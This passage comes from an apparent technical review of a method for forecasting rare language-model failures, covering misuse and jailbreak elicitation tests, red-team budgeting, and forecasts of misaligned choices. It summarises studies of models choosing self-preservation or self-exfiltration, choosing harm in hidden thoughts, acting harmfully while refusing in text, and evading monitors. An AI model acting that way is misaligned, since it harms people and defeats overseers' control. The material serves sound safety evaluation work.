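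An error in measuring a single query has a fairly small effect on the forecast. Suppose that in the set with a slope of −2 the riskiest query had p = 0.001 instead of 0.0001, while the other nine stayed the same. Refitting the line gives a slope of −1.66 and a worst-query forecast of 0.62 at n = 100,000. If the riskiest query had p = 0.00001, the slope would be −2.27 and the forecast 0.26. A hundredfold difference in one measurement changes the forecast by a factor of only about 2.4, because the other nine points also determine the fit. A systematic error that compresses or spreads all ten scores changes the forecast more. For example, a tester who samples only 100 answers per query cannot observe a spread like the one in the first row, where every probability is far below 0.01.

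### From a Gumbel maximum to a straight line

None of the six steps guarantees that the highest scores lie on a line, or that they continue along it beyond the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues argue for both by deriving the line from the assumption that the maximum score follows a Gumbel distribution. They support that assumption by analogy with the training of language models.

The derivation starts from batches of queries. Suppose that the highest score in a batch of 100 has a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β. As explained earlier, the logarithm of its survival function is then close to −ψ/β + μ/β for high scores. The chance that a batch contains a score above ψ is 1 − (1 − S(ψ))^100, which is about 100·S(ψ) when S(ψ) is small. Taking logarithms gives the tail for single queries:

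log S(ψ) ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β − log 100

This is the line from step 4, with slope a = −1/β. The batch size affects only the intercept, so the slope is the same for any batch size where the assumption holds.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution closely even for very rare scores. Extreme value theory shows only that the maximum approaches its limit as the batches grow. For example, the normal distribution has a Gumbel limit, but its log S is curved. The normal tail falls in proportion to e^(−x²/2)/x, according to *Characterization of valid auxiliary functions for representations of extreme value distributions* (2023). *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) describes the class of distributions with a Gumbel limit as very large.

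These distributions share a weaker property, which *An entropic view of Pickands' theorem* (2008) states in terms of excesses, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. For distributions with a Gumbel limit, the excesses follow an exponential distribution. The tail above the threshold is therefore close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale, but its slope can change as the threshold rises. The average excess stays the same for the exponential distribution but shrinks for the normal distribution, so the normal distribution's slope of log S steepens from about −3.4 at the value that one draw in 1,000 exceeds to −4.5 at the value that one in 100,000 exceeds.

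A Gumbel limit justifies fitting a line over a short stretch of the tail but doesn't determine how far the line can extend. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, for distributions of this class, the error from the tail's curvature becomes small compared with the unavoidable noise as the evaluation set grows and the ratio n/m stays fixed. They add that this error may still matter at the sizes they use. Jones and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method could test which extreme-value family fits each set of scores.

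### The analogy with training

For the Gumbel assumption, Jones and colleagues drew on work about how language models improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text. They measured the loss, the average of −log p over the correct next tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. The loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used for training, and this power law held across eight orders of magnitude. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Jared Kaplan is also a co-author of the forecasting paper.

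The connection is closest when the unwanted behaviour is one fixed sentence. In that case −log p is the model's total loss on that sentence, ψ is the negative logarithm of the loss, and the number of queries plays the role of computing power. If the loss falls by a similar power law, the highest score should grow roughly as

ψ_max ≈ c·log n + d

for some constants c and d. Solving the fitted line for ψ gives exactly this form, with c = −1/a and d = −b/a. Scores whose maximum keeps growing in this way have an exponential tail, and their maximum has a Gumbel limit. The analogy therefore enters at a single point, the move from training to sampling queries, and the rest is derivation.

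That point is weak because training adjusts a model's parameters in response to its errors, with each adjustment building on the last, while drawing queries at random involves no such feedback. How the best of n queries improves as n grows depends only on how the scores are distributed, and the regularity that Kaplan and colleagues observed in training does not constrain that distribution. It can make a power law seem a natural first guess, as Jones and colleagues intended, but a different pattern among sampled queries would not contradict anything known about training.

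The rates can also differ. An exponent of −0.05 corresponds to a slope of a = −20, so ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. In the worked example, where a = −2, ten times as many queries lower −log p by 68%.

Training loss also has a floor, which the fitted line lacks. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the power law in their largest models, but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) described the loss for images, video, combined images and text, and mathematical problems as a power law plus a constant. The constant is the floor, and more computing power cannot remove it because even a perfect model cannot predict the next piece of data with certainty.

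A similar floor for −log p would cap the elicitation probability p. A cap is plausible when the behaviour is one exact sentence, since a model can reveal a secret in many different wordings. Suppose the most effective possible query gets the exact sentence only one time in ten. Then no query has p above 0.1, but the line in the worked example passes 0.1 at about 16,000 queries and over-predicts the worst case beyond that. A checker that accepts any wording would raise the cap, perhaps close to 1.

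### What the line describes

Extreme value theory does not favour ψ over other scales that have no upper limit, such as the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which also runs from minus infinity to infinity. A line on the log-odds scale with the same height and slope at one query in 1,000 as in the worked example would agree with the ψ line near that point. But it would put the riskiest of 100,000 queries above 0.9999 instead of at 0.40.

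Pernice and Aranguri note in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that each point Jones and colleagues fit comes from a different query, so the power law may reflect how much harm the different prompts in a dataset tend to provoke more than how the model's answers vary in any one situation. They regard the two questions as complementary, and their own method extrapolates for one prompt at a time. They blend the next-token predictions of the open model Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed, then measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request.

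The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend moves towards the original model, so Pernice and Aranguri extend the line to the original. On 200 harmful requests, their method separated prompts that the model would occasionally comply with from those it never complied with in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as plain sampling, with up to 30 times fewer answers. The method could supply the small elicitation probabilities that the Gumbel-tail method needs as input, although Pernice and Aranguri warn that their straight line is also an empirical pattern that may fail elsewhere.

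The fitted line is specific to a model and a source of queries, so n counts only queries from that source. Suppose the 1,000 queries in the worked example were all attempts to obtain dangerous information, and such attempts make up 1% of real traffic. For a deployment of 10 million messages, n is then about 100,000, and the worst-query forecast is 0.40.

The developer could reach the same answer by including the harmless messages in the population. If their elicitation probabilities are practically zero, including them divides every survival value in the tail by 100, which lowers b by log 100 and leaves the slope unchanged. The forecast at n = 10 million is again 0.40. Either way, the developer has to know the share of risky queries. The forecast for the same 10 million messages would be 0.05 if attempts made up 0.1% of traffic, and 0.75 if they made up 10%.

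## Misuse forecasts checked against held-out queries

The Gumbel-tail method fits a line to ten scores, and the case for it depends on whether that line also predicts the scores of queries outside the fit. Jones and colleagues ran their largest test of this on misuse, meaning attempts to get dangerous information out of a model. They generated far more queries than a developer would normally test and calculated the elicitation probability of each one. They then used small random subsets as evaluation sets and large subsets as deployment sets, and compared each forecast with what the deployment set contained.

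### How the experiment worked

The researchers wrote 19 questions, ten about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. They generated queries for each question with a version of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned to help without refusing. They told it to write a prompt that used a plausible scenario to get another model to answer the question, without hinting at the answer. They ran this instruction 100,000 times per question at temperature 1, then discarded any query that contained the key word of the answer.

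Every query for a question therefore comes from the same source, and the method's assumption that queries are drawn independently from one distribution holds by construction. The simulated attackers also do not adapt their queries to the model's earlier responses.

The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. A base model has learned to predict text, but its developer has not yet trained it to act as an assistant or refuse harmful requests. For the forecasts of worst-query risk, p was the probability that the model would answer with one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact. With 19 questions, 100,000 queries per question and four models, computing p took up to 7.6 million forward passes.

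Evaluation sets had m = 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 queries, and deployment sets had n = 10,000 to 90,000, in steps of 10,000. For each combination of m and n, Jones and colleagues split the pool into as many separate groups of m + n queries as would fit and made one forecast per group. A pool of 100,000 queries gives nine groups when n is 10,000, but only one when n is 50,000 or more. Each combination with n that large therefore has at most 76 forecasts, one for each pairing of question and model.

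### The baseline and the two error measures

The log-normal baseline assumes that the elicitation scores ψ are normally distributed, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normal. Jones and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all m scores, then use the average maximum of n draws from that normal distribution as the forecast. The forecast is about μ + 3.85σ for 10,000 queries and μ + 4.39σ for 100,000.

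Suppose that 1,000 scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The baseline's forecast for 100,000 queries is a score of −1.68, or p = 0.005. If the ten highest scores were each 0.5 higher, the mean and standard deviation would barely change, and the forecast would rise only to 0.007. But the riskiest query in the evaluation set would then typically have p = 0.01, so the baseline would predict a lower maximum for 100,000 queries than the developer had already seen in 1,000. The baseline underestimates the maximum in this way whenever the top of the distribution is heavier than its middle suggests.

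Jones and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. The absolute error is the difference between the forecast and actual probabilities, and the log error is the difference between their base-10 logarithms. If the forecast is 0.001 and the actual probability is 0.1, the absolute error is 0.099 and the log error is 2. If the forecast is 0.5 and the actual probability is 0.9, the absolute error is larger, at 0.4, but the log error is smaller, at 0.26.

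### Results for the riskiest query

Averaged over all combinations of m and n, the log error for worst-query risk was 1.67 with the Gumbel-tail method (a factor of nearly 50) and 2.37 with the baseline (a factor of about 235). If a developer uses the Gumbel-tail method to forecast a worst-query risk of one in 10,000, an error of average size would mean the true risk is about one in 210 or one in 470,000.

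The table gives the mean log error for some of the deployment sizes, and its last column averages over all nine.

| Method | m | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 80,000 | n = 90,000 | All n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail | 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.87 | 1.33 | 2.02 |
| Gumbel-tail | 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 1.16 | 1.70 |
| Gumbel-tail | 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.81 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| Gumbel-tail | 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
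| Log-normal | 100 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.61 | 2.77 | 2.41 |
| Log-normal | 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.54 | 2.51 | 2.33 |

Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error from a factor of about 105 to about 22. Jones and colleagues conjecture that this is because the top ten scores of a larger set are more likely to lie in the extreme tail, where the linear fit should hold. The baseline hardly improved, since 100 scores are enough to estimate a mean and standard deviation fairly well. The baseline was marginally more accurate with the smallest evaluation and deployment sets, but the Gumbel-tail method was more accurate in the other 35 combinations.

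The effect of deployment size is less clear. Jones and colleagues write that both methods get worse as n grows, the Gumbel-tail method more gradually. The baseline's errors do rise with n. The Gumbel-tail method's errors also rise with n at m = 500, but at m = 100 and m = 200 they are lower at 90,000 queries than at 10,000, which is odd because the larger deployment requires a longer extrapolation.

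One possible cause is that some questions dropped out of the last column. The researchers had removed queries containing the key word, which may have left those questions with fewer than 90,000 queries. The sharp fall between 80,000 and 90,000 in all four Gumbel-tail rows fits this explanation, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

The two methods also tend to err in opposite directions. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%, and the baseline's underestimates were larger. This difference may matter more than the difference in average error to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method would be too low half the time, so both are biased. The Gumbel-tail method tends to forecast too high, mostly because of noise in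 the top ten scores, as a later section explains.

### Two figures for the share of good forecasts

In their introduction, Jones and colleagues report that 86% of misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. They repeat this figure in their summary for general readers and give no other accuracy figure for misuse there. In the section on worst-query risk, however, they report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and they do not explain how the two figures relate.

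The 72% seems to cover every combination of m and n, while the 86% covers only one. That combination's evaluation size, 900, is not listed in the design, but it is close to 1,000, and the mean log error for 1,000 queries forecasting 90,000 was 1.21, among the lowest in the grid. The two figures are therefore compatible, but the 86% describes one of the method's best settings. It also comes from few forecasts, at most 76 if the researchers split the pool as they did elsewhere. With 76 forecasts, its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

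Both shares are surprising given the mean log errors. A forecast within a factor of ten has a log error of at most 1. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and the mean log error over the same forecasts was 1.67, the other 28% must have had an average log error of at least (1.67 − 0.72)/0.28 ≈ 3.4, a factor of about 2,500. Their average would be that low only if every forecast in the 72% missed by exactly a factor of ten. If the 72% had an average log error of 0.4, the other 28% averaged 4.9, a factor of more than 80,000.

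Most forecasts were fairly close, but a sizeable minority were very far off. A developer who makes one forecast cannot tell which kind it is, because the method does not give an uncertainty estimate. Jones and colleagues list adding one as future work.

How much the large misses matter depends on the size of the probabilities. When p is small, a modest error in the elicitation score ψ can be a huge error in log p. If the forecast score is always 0.3 too high, the errors for four true values of the worst-query risk are as shown in the table.

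| True worst-query risk | Forecast | Absolute error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | 4 × 10^−8 | 4 × 10^−8 | 2.6 |
| 10^−6 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Jones and colleagues note that the average absolute errors in this experiment were all below 0.02. But the probability of one exact sentence is usually very small, so always forecasting zero would usually give a tiny absolute error too.

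Some of the largest log errors may matter little in practice. A forecast of 10^−8 for a true risk of 10^−13 has a log error of 5, but a developer expecting 90,000 queries would conclude from either number that the sentence being forecast is very unlikely to appear. A forecast of 10^−7 for a true risk of 0.01 has the same log error and would be a serious failure. The published averages combine both kinds of error.

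### How many queries cross a threshold

Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts of behaviour frequency, the share of queries above a chosen threshold. For this test they switched from the probability of the whole sentence to the probability of its key word given the words before it, because few queries would have made the whole sentence likely enough to cross any substantial threshold. They used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and drew 1,000 random evaluation sets per question. They made a forecast only if fewer than one query in m crossed the threshold, where m is the size of the evaluation set, so the developer in this test would usually have seen no such query, or at most one or two.

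The Gumbel-tail method had a mean log error of 0.84 with 100 evaluation queries and 0.76 with 1,000. Across all evaluation sizes the mean was 0.80, or a factor of about six. If one query in 10,000 crosses the threshold, an error of that size would produce a forecast of one in 1,600 or one in 63,000.

The baseline's errors were 3.31 orders of magnitude with 100 queries and 4.04 with 1,000, or factors of about 2,000 and 11,000. It may have got worse with more data partly because of the selection rule. With m = 1,000, the test covered only behaviours rarer than one in 1,000, which lie further from the middle of the distribution that the baseline describes.

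The baseline does much worse here than on worst-query risk because the normal distribution's tail falls steeply. About one draw in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above the mean, but only one in 3.5 million is more than five above it. If the baseline places a threshold five standard deviations above the mean, but queries exceed it as often as a normal variable exceeds four, its forecast frequency is 110 times too low. Jones and colleagues write that moderate underestimates of the highest probabilities become extreme underestimates of how many queries exceed a threshold.

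Averaging the 1,000 forecasts for each setting on a logarithmic scale, before comparing them with the truth, cut the Gumbel-tail error to 0.38 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.4), while the baseline's error stayed at 3.45. Averaging cancels the luck of which queries landed in each evaluation set, so the lower figure indicates that about half of the method's error came from that luck.

A developer could not expect this accuracy from a single small test. Even with m = 100, a thousand evaluation sets add up to 100,000 draws, equal to the size of the whole pool. For one evaluation set, the relevant number is 0.80.

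### The chance of at least one failure

Jones and colleagues used the fixed sentence again for aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. For each setting, they simulated ten deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries by drawing from the pool with replacement.

With 1,000 evaluation queries, the mean log error was 1.29 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.52 for the baseline, equivalent to being off by factors of about 19 and 330. The appendix labels these figures as absolute errors, but they can't be, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The Gumbel-tail method's error grew slowly, from 1.14 at 10,000 deployment queries to 1.36 at 500,000.

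The growth is slow partly because the simulated deployments draw all their queries from the same pool of 100,000. A simulated deployment of 500,000 repeats each query about five times and can never contain one riskier than the riskiest in the pool. The forecast, by contrast, extends the line to rarer and riskier queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure slightly understates the true risk above 100,000 queries. Results beyond that size are therefore weak evidence of whether the line continues to hold.

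This experiment also showed that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-30,000 chance of producing the sentence, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. A developer who looked only for successful jailbreaks would find none in such a deployment.

### A test that counts harmful answers

In their smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere.

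They wrote the queries with two instructions, the earlier one and a harder one that required every query to include the dangerous question itself. They first ran a trial of 100 queries with ten answers each, and kept only the cases where no query produced the key word in half or more of its answers. A developer would want a forecast in these cases, because in the others the problem is already visible in the trial.

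The forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean log error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Their absolute error is 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The log-normal baseline was unusable here, so they compared the forecasts with the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set, the estimate a developer would use if they assumed that deployment would be no worse than the test. This baseline had an absolute error of 0.29 and a log error of 0.47. Extrapolation therefore reduced the absolute error by about 40% or 60%, depending on which of the two reported errors is right.

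The most useful cases for a developer are those in which every evaluation query had an elicitation probability below 0.5 but at least one deployment query exceeded 0.5. In these cases, using the highest evaluation probability as the forecast gave a log error of 0.73, so the riskiest deployment query was typically about five times as risky as the riskiest evaluation query. The Gumbel-tail forecasts had a log error of 0.15, and 75% of them were above 0.5.

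The 75% is a good result, but it covers only the deployments in which a query crossed 0.5. Jones and colleagues do not report how often the forecast exceeded 0.5 when no query did. A method that always forecast 0.6 would catch every crossing, so the 75% alone cannot show how well the forecasts separate dangerous deployments from safe ones. The missing false-alarm rate is more important because about two thirds of the forecasts in the fixed-sentence experiment were too high.

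The drop in log error from 1.67 to 0.17 does not mean that the method works ten times better on realistic harm. The sampled probabilities were much larger, and a given error in ψ then produces a much smaller log error, as the table above illustrates. The extrapolations were also shorter, at most a hundredfold, because deployment sets had between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The easiest setting used 1,000 queries to forecast 1,000. A deployment set of 10,000 would leave no queries for a separate evaluation set, and the paper does not explain how the researchers handled this.

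The outcomes in this experiment are also estimates. Picking the highest sampled frequency inflates them, just as it inflates the top ten evaluation scores, so the forecasts can match the outcomes more closely than either matches the true values.

Forecasts of behaviour frequency from sampled answers had a mean log error of 0.76, or 0.52 after averaging over evaluation sets, close to the keyword results. Jones and colleagues also plotted the highest sampled scores against query rarity and found that many, but not all, of the plots were roughly straight. These results are the paper's best evidence that the pattern holds for answers a user might receive, and not only for the probability of a chosen sentence, but they cover one model and rely on a keyword check.

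### Narrow queries and older models

For each question in the main misuse experiments, one model generated all 100,000 queries from one instruction. The experiments therefore cannot resolve whether the regularity comes from the prompts or the model, a question Pernice and Aranguri raised. Jones and colleagues average over the four target models, so the published figures do not show whether a model trained to refuse was harder to forecast than a base model. Real traffic would include people who write in different languages, copy jailbreaks from forums or spend days refining one prompt, and a small sample could miss the rarest and most effective of these approaches.

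The log-normal baseline is also easy to beat. It uses no special information about the highest scores, and the example above shows that it can forecast a maximum below one already observed. Beating it shows that the top scores contain useful information that the average does not, but not that a straight line in ψ is the best way to use them. A stronger test would have included other tail models, such as one that estimates the extreme-value family from the data or one that fits a line on a different scale.

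The longest extrapolation to a held-out deployment set was from 100 queries to 90,000, just under three orders of magnitude. From 1,000 evaluation queries, where the forecasts were most accurate, it was just under two. Jones and colleagues say that generating millions or billions of queries to check longer forecasts would be prohibitively expensive. They expect the method to extend to such sizes with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in 2025 is 6.4 orders of magnitude, more than three times the distance they checked from 1,000 queries.

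Anthropic has since withdrawn every chat model in these experiments from its own platforms. Its *Model deprecations* page lists the retirement dates as 28 October 2025 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19 February 2026 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 20 April 2026 for Claude 3 Haiku. The company acknowledges that retiring models prevents researchers from running comparative studies, but it has committed to preserving the weights, so it could repeat the test itself. Its current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, are several generations newer. The old slopes do not matter, because a developer would fit a new line for each model, but whether the highest scores still fall on a line after much more safety training is an open question.

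No one appears to have published a rerun of the misuse test on newer models. Schwarzer and Niekum decided against one because it would have required releasing material with potential for misuse, and built their password game as a substitute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case among unseen queries from the observed distribution of probabilities. They did not extend a line beyond that distribution, so their result does not test the extrapolation.

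In the closest test to a replication, Schwarzer and Niekum applied the Gumbel-tail method to eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They forecast the probability of a different behaviour, beginning a reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word, and used prompts from real users. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, compared with about a third of the time in the misuse test.

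## Forecasts of misaligned choices and of where to spend a red-teaming budget

The misuse experiments simulated people trying to extract dangerous information, but Jones and colleagues also tested the method where nobody attacks the model. Companies that build products on a language model write their own system prompts, which might tell the model to act as a patient tutor or a brisk legal adviser. Some of these instructions may unintentionally make the model more willing to choose an action its developer would not want, such as resisting a shutdown. A developer with many business customers can test a sample of their system prompts and would like to know how badly the model will behave under the worst of the rest.

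### One question, 100,000 system prompts

The researchers built a population of about 100,000 system prompts by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 35 for each of 2,835 combinations of 21 domains (such as sales and medicine), 15 tones, three levels of specificity and three levels of reliance on examples. The same model wrote 107 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. Of these, 41 tested for power-seeking, 33 for self-preservation and 33 for self-exfiltration (moving the model's own weights or other important information to an outside location).

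In one question, a government agency asks the model for help with its decisions, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or design new ones. The researchers count designing new policies as power-seeking because the model would begin to shape the agency. That label is debatable, since a model might prefer the larger task only because it seems more useful. In a more clear-cut question on self-preservation, the model can either accept a temporary shutdown for an update or resist it.

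Each test ended with the start of the model's reply, up to the bracket before the letter of its choice. The elicitation probability p is the probability that the next token is the letter of the misaligned option, and it takes one forward pass to calculate.

Each forecast uses one fixed question, so p varies only with the system prompt. A "query" here is a system prompt paired with that question, and n counts system prompts rather than messages. If one product's system prompt raises p to 0.9, that risk applies to every conversation in which the product's model faces the choice.

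With two options, p = 0.5 is a natural threshold because at temperature zero the model always chooses the misaligned action if p is above 0.5 and never does if p is below. Jones and colleagues therefore counted a system prompt as inducing a misaligned action when p exceeded 0.5, and they did not forecast aggregate risk.

### Small errors near the ceiling

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the only model that answered the questions. The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 system prompts and the deployment sets 10,000 to 90,000, as in the misuse test. The table gives the average errors of the Gumbel-tail method and of the log-normal baseline.

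| Forecast | Absolute error, Gumbel-tail | Absolute error, log-normal | Log error, Gumbel-tail | Log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, single questions | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| The same, where no evaluation prompt had p above 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Worst-query risk, ten questions combined | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Behaviour frequency (share of prompts with p above 0.5) | – | – | 1.05 | 4.10 |

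For single questions, the average log error of 0.06 means the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.15, compared with nearly 50 for the fixed sentences in the misuse test. Most of this difference comes from the size of the probabilities. Because p cannot exceed 1, a forecast can be only slightly too high when the true value is near 1. If the riskiest system prompt has p = 0.9, a forecast can be too high by at most 0.1, which is a log error of 0.05. About three quarters of the forecasts in this experiment were too high, so this limit applied to most of the errors.

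Many of the questions were also easy to forecast. Once a system prompt in the evaluation set has pushed p past 0.5, the worst case in a much larger deployment almost certainly lies between 0.5 and 1. The average log error was 0.19 in the harder cases, where no evaluation prompt had passed 0.5, and 0.06 over all cases, so the harder cases made up at most about a third of the total.

In those harder cases, the Gumbel-tail method's absolute error was only 22% lower than the baseline's, compared with about 60% lower over all cases. In their summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues report only the overall figure, as an error 2.5 times lower. An absolute error of 0.14 can also change the conclusion when p is close to 0.5. If the forecast is 0.45, p for the worst system prompt might be 0.59, and the model would then choose the misaligned action every time at temperature zero.

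Behaviour frequency allows a fairer comparison between this experiment and the misuse test, because the shares being forecast are small and far from a ceiling. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only from evaluation sets in which no prompt passed 0.5. The Gumbel-tail method's average log error was 1.05, a factor of about 11, which is somewhat worse than its 0.80 for misuse. If one system prompt in 10,000 makes the model choose the misaligned action, an error of that size would give a forecast of one in 900 or one in 112,000. The error was about the same with larger evaluation sets, at 1.05 with 100 prompts and 1.03 with 1,000.

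The baseline's error of 4.10 is a factor of more than 12,000. When the researchers averaged the forecasts from many evaluation sets, the Gumbel-tail error halved to 0.54, but the baseline's rose to 5.39. (The main text describes the baseline as unchanged by the averaging, which does not match the appendix.)

The Gumbel-tail method under-predicted worst-query risk in about 24% of cases, and the baseline did so in roughly 90%. The Gumbel-tail method under-predicted less often when it extrapolated further. With 100 evaluation prompts, 27% of its forecasts were too low for 10,000 deployment prompts and 17% were too low for 90,000. The 17% figure comes from about 110 forecasts, because the pool allows only one split per question at 90,000 prompts, and those forecasts all drew on the same system prompts.

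A model's answer may depend on how a question happens to be worded, so Jones and colleagues also combined the answers to ten randomly chosen questions about the same trait. For each system prompt they took the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum of the ten probabilities. Suppose p is 0.01 for nine of the questions and 0.9 for the tenth. The mean is about 0.10, the geometric mean 0.016 and the minimum 0.01, so only the mean rises much because of the one high probability.

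The two methods performed about equally on these combined scores, though the baseline had the lower absolute error. A plausible reason is that combining ten questions smooths out extreme reactions to any one of them, which brings the scores closer to the normal distribution the baseline assumes. The baseline still under-predicted in 80% of these cases, compared with 22% for the Gumbel-tail method.

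One procedure produced all the system prompts, so the evaluation sets were more representative than a sample of real customers' prompts would be. Each domain accounts for nearly 5% of the pool, so a random sample of 100 prompts has about an 85% chance of containing all 21 domains.

### What a multiple-choice answer shows about conduct

Jones and colleagues warn that their questions were few and synthetic, and that a model's multiple-choice answers might not reflect its behaviour on open-ended prompts. Researchers have since gathered a lot of evidence on this gap.

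A model's choices depend partly on how the tester presents the options. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when AI agents should ask before acting, put the same 48 questions to ten models in five equivalent formats. Changing the format shifted the rate at which a model chose to act by up to 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, the least affected model, and up to 53 for GPT-OSS-20B, the most affected. Balancing the order of the options brought every model's choices closer to those of human annotators. Jones and colleagues print two example questions, both with the misaligned option as A, and do not mention varying the order. If they kept the order fixed, a model's preference for one letter would have shifted every p.

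*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two-option questions with free answers on self-preservation. In each case, an AI agent facing a threat to its existence can either act ethically and risk a shutdown or protect itself by causing harm. Across 50 cases and five models, the two formats mostly gave similar rates of harmful choices, but GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 91% of cases when given two options and 70% when answering freely.

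The framing of the question had a much larger effect. On 1,000 two-option cases, Lu and colleagues asked each model for a thought to show users and an inner thought that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat picked the harmful option in 0.9% of the thoughts for users and 92.7% of the hidden ones.

A model that can use software tools may act in ways that contradict its words. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of such models, an automated judge examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.6% of these cases, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in its text. For Llama-4-Scout, the share was 50%.

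Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute. In simulated replays, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A low p on a two-option question is therefore weak reassurance for a developer, because a model can recognise the harmless answer and still act otherwise.

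Questionnaires about a model's own habits are an even poorer guide. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 items about behaviours such as refusing too readily, and compared their answers with people's ratings of 2,500 open-ended responses. The average correlation was 0.09, close to zero. The gap between answers and behaviour is probably smaller for the questions that Jones and colleagues used, because choosing between two actions is closer to behaviour than describing oneself is.

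The best evidence that simple tests predict how models behave as agents comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They combined 29 tests, some of them multiple-choice, into one score for each of 13 models. They then ran the models as agents on 400 simulated tasks and counted how often each one completed a harmful objective without a monitoring model detecting it. The correlation between the score and this failure rate was 0.84, but with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual model-scenario pairs the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

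This result supports using a broad set of tests more than it supports using multiple-choice questions. The score multiplies a model's motives by its capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, so the motive questions may have contributed little to the correlation. At least one scenario also instructs the agent to do the harmful thing, which is to keep a hidden copy of a software exploit, so the failure rate partly measures obedience.

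Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, found that an intervention can improve multiple-choice results without clearly improving others. They removed suspicious examples from a real training dataset, and in most cases the models trained on the rest chose fewer misaligned options. In open-ended audits, those models did little better than models trained on all the data. They call their questions a proxy for misaligned behaviour, not a direct measurement of it.

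According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a prominent agentic experiment on 16 models gave the model no way to preserve its goal except harmful action, so the results may reflect problem-solving instead of self-preservation. A two-option question is even more restrictive, because the model cannot propose a third course of action.

None of these studies tested whether the system prompts that raise a model's p on a multiple-choice question also make it misbehave as an agent. A developer would need to know this before treating the forecasts as warnings about how the model will act. A tester could instead measure p directly from agent runs, but 100 runs for each of 1,000 system prompts would take 100,000 runs for a single scenario.

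### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive query writer

Developers also red-team their own models, attacking them to find weaknesses before outsiders do. In automated red-teaming, another model writes the attack queries. A red-teamer with a fixed budget may have to choose between a cheap model that can write many queries and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones.

Jones and colleagues tested whether forecasts could guide this choice, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the cheap writer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expensive one. The red-teamer wants to find the query most likely to produce one of the fixed sentences from the misuse test. They start with m queries from each writer, where m is between 100 and 1,000, and fit a line to each set. The budget then pays for either n Haiku queries, where n is between 10,000 and 90,000, or n/c Sonnet queries, where the price ratio c is 10, 20,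 50 or 100. The red-teamer compares the forecast Q(n) for Haiku with Q(n/c) for Sonnet and picks the writer with the higher value.

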